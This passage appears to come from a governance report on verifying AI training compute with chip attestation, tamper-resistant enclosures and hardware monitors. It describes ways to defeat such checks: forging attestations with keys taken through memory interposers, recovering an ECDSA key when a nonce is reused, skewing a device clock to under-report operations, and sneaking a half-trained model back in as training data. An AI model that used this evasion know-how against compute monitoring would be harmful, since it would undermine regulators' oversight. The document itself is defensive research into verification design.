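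On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers. The Sina news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes the simultaneous launch of Confidential Bare Metal, in which a customer runs sensitive work on a dedicated server and manages the software itself. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, points out that customers who use this mode have to build and secure the host operating system and everything above it. The TCB therefore includes the host operating system, which a confidential virtual machine is meant to exclude.

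The bare-metal customer is typically an AI developer, which would be the prover in a compute verification scheme. According to NVIDIA's product page, such customers "operate and verify the environment themselves". The mode is designed to protect the developer from the cloud provider, and an outside verifier would have to get its evidence from software that the developer controls.

Availability also lagged behind the announcements. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in June that Vera Rubin was entering volume production, with customer systems due in the autumn. In October, Super Protocol listed the GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks as "Expected" on its service. The cloud company CoreWeave said it intended to offer the Rubin generation's protection, starting with selected bare-metal servers. Designers of a scheme that needs rack-scale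 attestation should therefore ask for a working report from the actual rack.

### From loaded code to computing done

NVIDIA designed its attestation for a customer deciding whether to send a secret to a machine. Typically, as in the setup NVIDIA describes for its confidential containers, a key broker releases a model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The customer can ignore any machine that fails the check or doesn't respond, because it won't send that machine anything. A regulator, however, has no secret to withhold, and the machines that don't respond may be the ones it most needs to know about.

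In keeping with the attestation's original purpose, the evidence consists of identities, settings and firmware hashes, and includes no count of operations. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at start-up. A verifier that wants to know about compute use must trust at least four more things, none of which the GPU's attestation covers.

A GPU attestation that reports an operation total depends on an operation counter and a definition of what it counts. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs can do matrix arithmetic on 64-bit numbers by making several passes through units built for shorter ones. A meter at the arithmetic units would count every pass, so it would give a higher total than a meter that counts the requested calculations. The parties have to choose between these meters and decide how a 4-bit operation compares with a 16-bit one. The firmware that reads the counter and passes the total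 to the signing key also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

The verifier also relies on the device's clock. Suppose the meter estimates operations from how long the chip was busy. If the clock runs 10% slow, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is recorded as 9.9 × 10^25, just under a limit of 10^26. The verifier can catch this by sending challenges at times it chooses and comparing the time elapsed on the device's clock with the time elapsed on its own. Counting the chip's clock cycles isn't a reliable way to measure time, because GPUs change clock speed with load and temperature.

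The list also includes whatever shows which racks belong to the same cluster, because even a perfect attestation of a 72-GPU rack covers only a small part of a large training run. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, 10^26 operations in ninety days would take nearly 450 racks, and with chips five times as fast it would still take about 90. The racks communicate over an ordinary data-centre network, so the verifier relies on adapters, switches and cabling records outside the rack to tell one large run from ninety unrelated small ones. Some of this equipment can attest to its firmware, as BlueField-3 does, but a firmware hash doesn't show which machines the device exchanged data with.

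Finally, the verifier needs an inventory that includes machines without attestation. These might be older GPUs, another company's chips, or new GPUs that the prover never declared. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses several GPUs must receive all of them. If an eight-GPU server reports only five, the verifier therefore has good reason to ask about the other three. No comparable rule exists for a whole building, so the verifier must rely on sales records, inspections or other evidence from outside the chips.

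### The algorithms and the fused key

All the signers in the GB200 switch tray use the same two algorithms, SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA P-384 for signatures. If either algorithm fails, all the separate roots of trust fail.

ECDSA works with points on an elliptic curve. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point Q = d·G, where G is a fixed public point. Finding d from Q would take around 2^192 steps with the best published method for ordinary computers, far more than anyone could perform. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. To sign a message with hash z, the device picks a new random number k and computes

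r = the x-coordinate of k·G
s = (z + r·d) / k

with all the arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime q. The signature is the pair (r, s). The device must never use the same k for two different messages. If it does, anyone who has the two signatures can compute

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)
d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

and obtain the private key without touching the chip. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers used it to recover the key that signed the console's software. The random-number generator in each signing chip is therefore part of the TCB, unless the chip calculates k from the message and the key, as some versions of ECDSA do.

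A GPU attestation depends on the security of its hash function. If a prover could construct bad firmware with the same hash as an existing good version, it could run the bad version and still pass. A dishonest vendor would have an easier task because it writes both versions. It would only have to find any two useful files with the same hash, and could then show one to the auditors and load the other. Nobody has published a practical way of doing either with SHA-384.

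The designer of a scheme that runs for many years should also plan to replace ECDSA, because someone may build a quantum computer large enough to break it or find a faster way to break it with ordinary computers. The newer American post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

Replacing the algorithms is harder in the chip's hardware than in the root certificate. NVIDIA can publish a new root certificate, and verifiers can install it quickly. But nobody can change a key fused into the chip, and a boot ROM that supports only one signature algorithm will keep accepting firmware signed with it. New firmware could add a post-quantum key if the chip has enough memory and speed. ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum standards, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for ECDSA P-384.

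The new key would also need a certificate, and a GPU already installed in a distant data centre can prove its identity only by signing with the old key. Once someone can forge the old algorithm's signatures, an impostor can enrol a new key as easily as the real chip can, and the vendor or an inspector would have to visit the hardware or replace it. This is a reason to enrol second keys early if a scheme is meant to use today's GPUs for years.

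Old reports have the same weakness. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2029, a prover could forge an attestation dated 2026. To guard against this, the verifier can require the prover to submit a hash of each report when it is made, and keep the hashes in its own dated archive. A forged report wouldn't match any of them if the hash function is still secure.

### The inventory

The table lists these parts for a verifier checking an operation count on NVIDIA hardware. For several of them, an outside researcher is the most likely person to notice a failure, possibly long after the prover has exploited it.

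| Component | Who makes or runs it | What happens if it fails or is dishonest | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU signing key and random-number generator | NVIDIA and its chip manufacturers | A copy of the key signs for a chip that is elsewhere | The verifier, if one identity appears in two places at once |
| Boot ROM and external root of trust | NVIDIA and its suppliers | Bad firmware starts and reports a good hash | A laboratory that tests the chip |
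| GPU firmware and security processors | NVIDIA | An attacker takes control after the measurement, or gets a false report signed | The verifier, if the version has a known flaw; otherwise researchers |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Data leak, or work goes to the wrong GPU | Researchers who study the driver |
| CPU's TEE | Intel or AMD; NVIDIA for Vera | The operator reads the data or replaces the driver | Researchers; the GPU's report looks normal |
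| Host operating system, in bare-metal mode | The customer, often the prover | False or incomplete evidence reaches the verifier | The verifier, if it can measure the whole software stack |
| Roots of trust in the switch tray | NVIDIA | A switch, FPGA or controller runs altered firmware | A laboratory that tests the tray |
| TPM | TPM manufacturer | The record of start-up is false | Someone who tests the TPM |
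| Management controller | NVIDIA or the server maker | Reports are missing, old or from another tray | The verifier, if it sends its own random number and knows each tray's certificate |
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA and its provisioning facilities | A fake device has a real certificate | NVIDIA, through its production records; the verifier, through its inventory |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | Flawed firmware passes | Anyone able to analyse the firmware |
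| Certificate-status service | NVIDIA | A revoked key passes | The verifier, if it has another source of revocations |
| Checking software | NVIDIA, another supplier or the verifier | A bad report gets a "yes" | A verifier that repeats the check with different software |
| Operation counter | The chip's vendor or the maker of a separate monitor | The total is too low | The verifier, by running a job of known size |
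| Clock | The chip's vendor or the server maker | Busy time looks shorter than it was | The verifier, by comparing it with its own clock |
| Cluster records | The prover | One large run looks like many small ones | Inspectors who trace the network |
| Inventory of machines | The prover, vendor and resellers | Undeclared chips do the work | Inspectors, or anyone comparing sales records |
| ECDSA P-384 and SHA-384 | Public standards | Anyone with the method can forge reports or match hashes | Cryptographers, possibly after an attacker |

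## Protecting the trusted parts from the operator

Most of the machines in this inventory are in the prover's building, where the prover's staff can open them. Vendors of commercial TEEs guarantee little once a machine has been opened. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates whoever runs a chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. This separation is meant to hold against an administrator who controls all the ordinary software on the server, but not against one who physically tampers with the hardware.

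AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". In response to two similar attacks, Intel wrote that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", a limit it had documented publicly in 2021. Petrie and Aarne write that, as of April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

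As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a customer who relies on such a TEE distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, but trusts it as owner of the building. The cloud company usually has both roles. This arrangement is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, which would lose business if its staff attacked customers' machines. In compute verification, the company with both roles may be the prover.

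### Attacks on the memory

A server's main memory is on modules that plug in near the CPU, so a TEE has to encrypt data before sending them there. An interposer is a small circuit board between a module and its slot that can record or alter the signals passing through. Current server TEEs encrypt roughly as follows:

stored value = E(key, address, data)

The encryption formula has no random input, so the same data at the same address always produce the same stored value. Someone recording the traffic can notice repeats and gradually build a dictionary of stored values and their meanings without learning the encryption key. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel adopted the newer design to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

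Earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals). Theirs was the last of three such attacks published in autumn 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes one that cost about the same and worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. SGX is an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The other attack, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needs a module costing less than 50 euros, which interferes with the signals so that a forbidden memory location becomes reachable from a permitted address.

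| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | What the attacker obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive DDR4 interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The key that signs attestations | Intel: out of scope, no entry planned in the public list of vulnerabilities |
| Battering RAM | Active DDR4 interposer, under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Protected data; on SGX, also the power to overwrite them | Both vendors: out of scope |
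| TEE.fail | Passive DDR5 interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA GPU attestation through the CPU | Intel's certification key for a machine; customers' keys on AMD | AMD: no mitigation planned; Intel: position unchanged |

The vendors have partial defences. Intel recommends a memory integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations among those the newer attack affects, and an integrity check does not stop an attacker from reading memory. AMD added a start-up check for duplicate memory addresses after an earlier attack by the Leuven group, but Battering RAM evades it by creating the duplicates after start-up. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

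An interposer can extract Intel's attestation keys because they pass through main memory. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key that belonged to software in a confidential virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. This would still be serious for a verifier whose operation meter runs in such a virtual machine, because the key that signs the count would be exposed.

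Some attacks need no soldering. A side channel leaks a secret through a by-product of computation, such as timing, power use or memory access patterns. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the examples of Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and Plundervolt, which uses a voltage control meant for performance tuning to cause errors that reveal keys. Repeated values in encrypted memory are also a side channel, and a malicious hypervisor could once read them without extra hardware. AMD now hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues describe the channel as closed on current chips, but Chuang and colleagues reopened it by reading the memory bus directly.

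Side channels are a particular problem for compute meters. A chip's performance counters could help a verifier compare declared work with actual use, but Gloria Z points out that researchers have also used them to recover secrets from AMD's TEE. A meter that reports one total per day reveals much less than one that reports every millisecond, but it is less useful for distinguishing types of work.

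### What one stolen key can do

Each Intel server has its own certification key, which Intel certifies. That key certifies the attestation keys that sign the server's reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and use them to attest that any code they chose was running in a TEE, on any CPU.

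The prover could use that one key to sign reports for a hundred servers with no working TEE. Every report would carry the original CPU's identity, but an ordinary customer might not notice, because one server can host many confidential virtual machines and customers typically check only that a report comes from a genuine, patched chip.

The stolen key also undermines GPU attestation, which relies on software in the CPU's TEE to tie the GPU's report to a particular server. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's part of the attestation, presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work with no TEE protection.

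A verifier can limit this by keeping a list of CPU identities and accepting each one for a single declared server. The prover then needs a separate key for every server it wants to lie about, but that may not be many. Gloria Z calculates that in about 100 days, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations, the limit on training runs in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. With eight GPUs per server, 1% is thirteen servers. The prover can use the same interposer on all of them, so it mainly needs labour.

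Checking identities doesn't protect a secret that many machines share. Secret Network, a blockchain system, kept the same master key in the TEE of every participating computer, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by breaking into one of them. An AI developer that gives all its servers the same key for decrypting model weights takes the same risk.

### Patching, version numbers and revocation

When someone finds a flaw in a TEE, the vendor responds with a process called TCB recovery. The vendor releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number and certifies new keys for that version. Verifiers stop accepting the old version, and the vendor revokes any keys known to have leaked. The new keys are essential because an attacker who had extracted an old key could otherwise forge a report with the new version number.

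AMD's first encrypted virtual machines had exactly this problem, since each chip signed with one permanent key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how SEV-SNP was supposed to solve it. Every chip contains a secret root seed, from which its start-up code computes a different seed for each firmware version v, from 0 to 255. Leaving out the repetition of this process for several layers of firmware, the rule is

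seed(v) = the root seed hashed 255 − v times

The seed for version 5 has been hashed 250 times, and the seed for version 6 only 249 times. Firmware version 5 can hash its seed once more to get the seed for version 4, but it can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 6. An attacker who takes over version 5 can therefore forge reports for version 5 and below, but a verifier that requires version 6 will reject them.

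The scheme depends on nobody extracting the root seed. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract it from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, and a prover has both on its own servers. With the root seed, Shen and Qin could forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

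Shen and Qin's attack relied on one flaw in the unpatchable boot ROM and another in the protection of the fuses that store the root seed. AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. The first step does depend on a flaw AMD announced in 2021. But AMD's remedy for SEV-SNP users was to let verifiers recognise the vulnerable firmware by its version number, and anyone with the root seed can forge that number. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their result doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness.

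TCB recovery also fails against interposers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing CPUs. If Intel issued new keys, the same equipment could extract those too. Revoking only the stolen keys requires knowing which keys were stolen, and the KU Leuven researchers warn that their attack leaves no trace. Revoking every vulnerable machine's key would disqualify several generations of servers at once. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. The parties to a long-lived scheme should therefore agree in advance what happens when a whole generation of chips turns out to have a permanent flaw, including how long the prover has to replace the chips and what evidence the prover provides in the meantime.

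### Detecting and responding to tampering

Another approach is to protect the hardware with an enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond some attackers' budgets, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could defeat it. By these definitions, an enclosure that is tamper-proof against a company may be only tamper-resistant against a state.

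Seals and cameras are the simplest tamper-evident measures. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and data centres usually have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating them on a large fraction of a data centre's machines without anyone noticing would be hard. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard for AI hardware is tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard suits a covert adversary, but it protects less against theft of model weights, because an inspector can't undo the theft.

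More elaborate enclosures have a fine conductive mesh in the walls. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or displaces a conductor. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many independent sensors, any of which can raise the alarm, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by attacking a single point. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise the prover could unplug the machine and open it undetected.

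A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret key and works without a battery. If the PUF uses differences in the enclosure's mesh, the device can measure the mesh whenever it needs the key instead of storing the key. Cutting through the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key, which it needs to sign attestations and decrypt its data.

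Petrie and Aarne identify several weaknesses in this design. Reconstructing the key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a fine probe. Losing the key also doesn't necessarily stop the chip from computing. The designer could encrypt the firmware so that the chip can't run without the key, but if all the chips use the same firmware, one leaked decrypted copy would get them all working again.

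How the enclosure should respond when someone opens it depends on what it protects. To keep data secret, it erases the keys and the data. The verifier must also find out, so that nobody puts the compromised machine back into service. Petrie and Aarne propose that every device regularly send an "all OK" signal, whose absence triggers an investigation. An enclosure that enforces limits on future use could permanently disable the chip with a surge from charged capacitors, which designers could add to existing boards. It could also use thousands of one-time switches inside the chip, but these would require a new chip design. A third, more experimental option is a reactive material that burns out critical parts of the chip.

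False alarms are expensive if they permanently destroy the hardware. In a data centre with 10,000 enclosures that each give a false alarm once a century on average, about a hundred working enclosures would be destroyed every year, or about two a week. Erasing a key is much cheaper because an inspector can examine the machine and enrol a new key, but even then O'Gara and colleagues expect frequent alarms to disrupt training.

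Tamper-responsive enclosures protect small cryptographic devices that store keys for banks and governments. FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, has four levels, and the highest requires the device to detect intrusion from any side and erase its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products at level 4, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these products, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The lack of known breaks is less reassuring because the manufacturers publish little about how the protections work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't say how much breaking each one would cost.

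### Heat, repairs and the size of the box

An AI chip produces far more heat than a cryptographic device. NVIDIA's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and the heat has to leave through or around whatever encloses the chip. If the mesh lies between the chip and its cooler, it adds a temperature difference of

heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

A plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree and an area of 16 square centimetres, would make a 10-watt device about 2 °C hotter. It would make a 1,200-watt chip 250 °C hotter, which would destroy it. A ceramic that conducts heat 500 times better would add only half a degree at that power, not counting the joints between the layers, but the designer would have to build the sensing mesh into the ceramic.

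The enclosure can instead surround both the chip and its cooler, in which case the heat has to leave through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe, with a radio sensor that detects changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the wall.

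The designer also has to decide how much hardware to put in each enclosure. An enclosure around a single chip leaves an attacker little surface to work on, and breaching it might take tools as specialised as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. But it has to fit that chip very closely. An enclosure for a server tray or a rack can follow standard dimensions, so it is quicker to design, but one breach exposes every GPU inside.

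Larger boxes also make repairs harder, since ideally nobody opens a box once it is sealed. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, the chance of at least one failure per year would be 34% in a box with eight GPUs and 97% in a box with 72. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare chips. Spares are easier to use in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

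TEE.fail attacked NVIDIA's attestation through the CPU's memory, so even a perfect enclosure around the GPU alone would not have stopped it. If the scheme relies on a CPU's TEE, the enclosure must also contain the CPU and its memory modules, which favours enclosing at least a whole tray. A small enclosure makes more sense if the monitor inside can sign its own reports without relying on the CPU.

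### Who guards the machine

Vendors usually answer all these attacks by saying that a weak TEE is good enough in a well-guarded building. Guarding the building does help, because installing an interposer requires someone to open the server. But ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who guards it, so an attacker could take a TEE home, attack it there and claim that it is in a secure data centre.

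Sakurai proposes to close this gap with a second certificate. The organisation that guards a machine reads the CPU's unique identity from evidence signed by the vendor, then signs a certificate for that identity. The verifier checks the attestation as usual and looks for a matching certificate. A key stolen from a machine outside the organisation fails this test, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's identity. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

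Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD gives registered cloud companies special signing keys that identify them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, and adds a machine only after a majority vote of its members. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, so its security depends on who guards them.

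Guarding the hardware works best under domestic regulation, when an AI developer rents its chips from an independent cloud company. The cloud company has little to gain from helping its customer cheat, and the regulator can inspect its buildings and prosecute it. Bribery is still possible, and KU Leuven names maintenance staff as one route to the hardware. A developer that owns its data centre, as Google does, guards the hardware itself. Petrie and Aarne suggested in April 2025 that limited TEE security might be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the TEE. Attacks costing under $1,000 have since weakened that argument, because a handful of employees could carry one out. Regulators should add seals and surprise inspections when a developer owns its data centre.

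For exported chips, a certificate from the foreign owner is not evidence that the owner hasn't tampered with them. The assurance is stronger if a company from the exporting state runs the data centre, because that company has to answer to the exporter's courts. But the data centre is still in the host state, whose police or intelligence service may be able to get in. Guarding it is therefore adequate only if the host government has no interest in tampering with the chips.

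Guarding the machines fails between rival states if the prover supplies the guards. Gloria Z considers key extraction through the memory bus relatively easy in a treaty setting. Inspectors from the other side could watch the machines instead, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at first. But an inspector left alone with a server could install an interposer too, and use it to steal the prover's model weights. The two states would need to guard the machines jointly, so that neither could open an enclosure unless the other was present.

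## Building a small trusted monitor

Joint guards can keep an interposer out of a server, but they can't tell whether the parts already inside can be trusted. The inventory of what the verifier relies on in an NVIDIA system has eighteen entries. A designer can shorten that list by adding one small device that monitors the AI chip, so that the verifier relies on this device instead of much of the rest of the machine.

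### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a device go back to 1972, when a study for the US Air Force led by James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to access a file or other object. The mechanism must run at every access, be impossible to bypass or alter, and be small enough to analyse completely. The Orange Book later required a reference monitor for its highest grades.

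A monitor of AI compute checks the data and instructions going in and out of an accelerator, or AI chip. An accelerator has several connections, so it is hard to rule out that some traffic bypasses the monitor. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, for example, a monitor in the network cards would miss the NVLink traffic between the GPUs. If each GPU sustains 2 × 10^15 operations per second, one rack performs 10^24 operations, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 80 days. During such a run, the only traffic through the monitor might be training data going in and a finished model coming out.

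The monitor must run at every access, so it can never be off. A single attestation check at start-up doesn't meet this condition. The monitor would also miss data left in memory from before it started, so Petrie and Aarne begin their operation count by switching the accelerator off long enough to clear its memory.

An enclosure protects the monitor against drills and probes, but not against someone who can install new firmware, so the update process has to be as secure as the enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the circuits that respond to tampering are separate from the monitoring processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

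Keeping a monitor small partly means leaving features out, although some useful ones add little code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Wilde and colleagues that gave a TEE trusted time, rollback protection and secure migration between machines with about 750 extra lines of trusted code. A compute monitor needs at least trusted time and rollback protection.

In 1981, when security kernels had become too large and complex to verify, John Rushby proposed another way to keep the critical part small. His separation kernel just divides a processor into partitions that behave like separate machines and restricts communication between them to declared channels. In a compute monitor, one partition could read network traffic, another keep the operation count, and a third hold the signing key. An attacker who took over the network partition could send false data to the counting partition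 but couldn't read the key.

The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, having concluded that a conforming kernel was not enough by itself to give confidence in the larger system. In the example, the kernel can enforce its partitions perfectly while the signing partition signs a false count.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

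The flexHEG design applies these ideas to AI chips. Its guarantee processor collects measurements from the accelerator and checks them against a rule. If the measurements satisfy the rule, the processor signs a certificate, which the owner can show to a verifier without revealing the model or the data. Petrie and Aarne argue that auditors can examine this processor much more thoroughly than a whole accelerator. They say it is smaller and simpler, and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

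Their list of requirements is long for a small device. The processor needs a reliable clock, a random-number generator, secure boot with rollback protection, circuits for public-key cryptography, and enough storage for months of logs. They would also like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, so it can repeat some of the accelerator's work. At the rate assumed above, that is about 10^13 operations per second, far more than a typical security chip can perform. They think a slower processor might be enough.

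A guarantee processor that sits beside the accelerator depends on the data it can obtain, which an attacker may be able to falsify on the way. The interlock avoids this weakness for traffic because it occupies the only path into and out of the accelerator. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the designer needs less information from the vendor and can adapt the monitor to new chips more quickly. However, the interlock has to keep up with the traffic and may need an upgrade whenever the network gets faster.

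Because interlocks control encryption, they can also establish which accelerators form a cluster. A GPU's own attestation does not establish this. The prover first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its declared recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority that must also approve the connection. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each recipient and sends it. An accelerator that isn't on the list can't decrypt the data it receives. But each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so one compromised recipient can read that sender's traffic and forge messages from it.

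Petrie and Aarne use this arrangement to count the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and reports a total of 3,000. If B returns its result and A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000, A reports 5,000 although the two have performed only 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every accelerator i that could have influenced its data, and sends the whole log along with any output. The receiver updates its own log with

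entry(i) = max(own entry(i), received entry(i))

and adds up the entries only when it needs a total. A log covering a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

A prover could try to get around the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has signed for it or it is old enough. If the data had to be three months old and each run were limited to 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and more than two years.

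All of this assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed, which it can't get from the traffic alone. It could read the accelerator's performance counters, but then the accelerator is no longer a black box and its counters are back in the trusted set. Making a rough estimate from power use or rechecking a sample of the results would avoid trusting the counters.

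### Where to put the monitor

A monitor placed closer to where the chip does its arithmetic can observe more of the computation, but its designer usually depends more on the chip's vendor. The table compares four positions for the monitor, using Petrie and Aarne's analysis.

| Position | What it sees | What the verifier still has to trust | Help needed from the chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Instructions, memory and internal state | The vendor's design and the factory that makes the chip | Full cooperation, over years for new circuits |
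| Network card | Traffic between servers; possibly accelerator memory | The card, the enclosure around its link to the accelerator, and the absence of other paths | Some, plus cooperation from the data-centre operator |
| Management module | Power use and board status; possibly accelerator memory | The wiring and components that supply its readings | Little |
| Software in the CPU's TEE | Code and data that the prover loads through it | The CPU, GPU, driver and TEE | Little beyond existing confidential computing |

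New circuits on the die are the hardest for an attacker to reach or disconnect, but using processors that are already there would be quicker. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors on each GPU, and the one that communicates with the driver has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers. A firmware update could turn one of these into a guarantee processor. But only NVIDIA can sign that firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm how it behaves on a chip whose design is secret.

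Memory is another place close to the arithmetic where a monitor could sit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) mentions proposals to put small chips in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to monitor memory traffic. Every leading accelerator uses HBM, so one design might suit several vendors' products. Petrie and Aarne point out that current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, although its manufacturers are trying to add some.

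Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It can be replaced, since Amazon already fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The card can also request reads of accelerator memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device reach memory without using the CPU. However, the request passes through other components, which a skilled attacker could alter to return false data. As of 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked such reads by other companies' devices. To make the card a true interlock, the designer would have to extend the enclosure around the whole rack or put monitors on the NVLink connections too.

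The management module is a plug-in board for remotely administering a server. It has little effect on performance, so replacing it causes less disruption than replacing a network card. But it isn't on the main data path, and an attacker can more easily falsify what it reads. It suits a scheme that needs a second source of evidence, such as power readings to compare with declared work.

A software monitor is the quickest to deploy but does the least to reduce the trusted set. It relies on the same TEEs that researchers have broken with equipment costing under $1,000, and the prover can run other software when nobody requires a report. As of April 2026, Ansari rated TEE-based attestation of AI workloads as needing research and development. Developers can still use a software monitor to test rules that will later run on dedicated hardware.

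### The cost of encrypting the traffic

An interlock has to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, and the cost depends mainly on how much data crosses the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate it for NVIDIA's H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. AES-256, a standard cipher, takes roughly 50 operations per byte, and checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of the chip's computing power is then

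share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Connection | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 3 TB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better than the GPU's general arithmetic units. Even so, the position of the boundary matters, because encrypting memory traffic takes over twenty times as much computation as encrypting the PCIe connection. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure and encrypting only what leaves the server therefore takes less. Modern network cards already include circuits that can encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second.

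Encryption need not cause serious delay. Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM, a mode in which the circuit can compute a stream of apparently random bits before the data arrive, then combine them with the data in a single step. But the device must never use the same key and starting number for two messages, since an attacker could then forge messages and read some of the data. The component that supplies the starting numbers therefore belongs in the trusted computing base.

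### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a vendor would need 1 to 4 years to add a monitor to all its leading chip designs. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from frontier AI development, the training of the most advanced models. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the vendor started in December 2026, it would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

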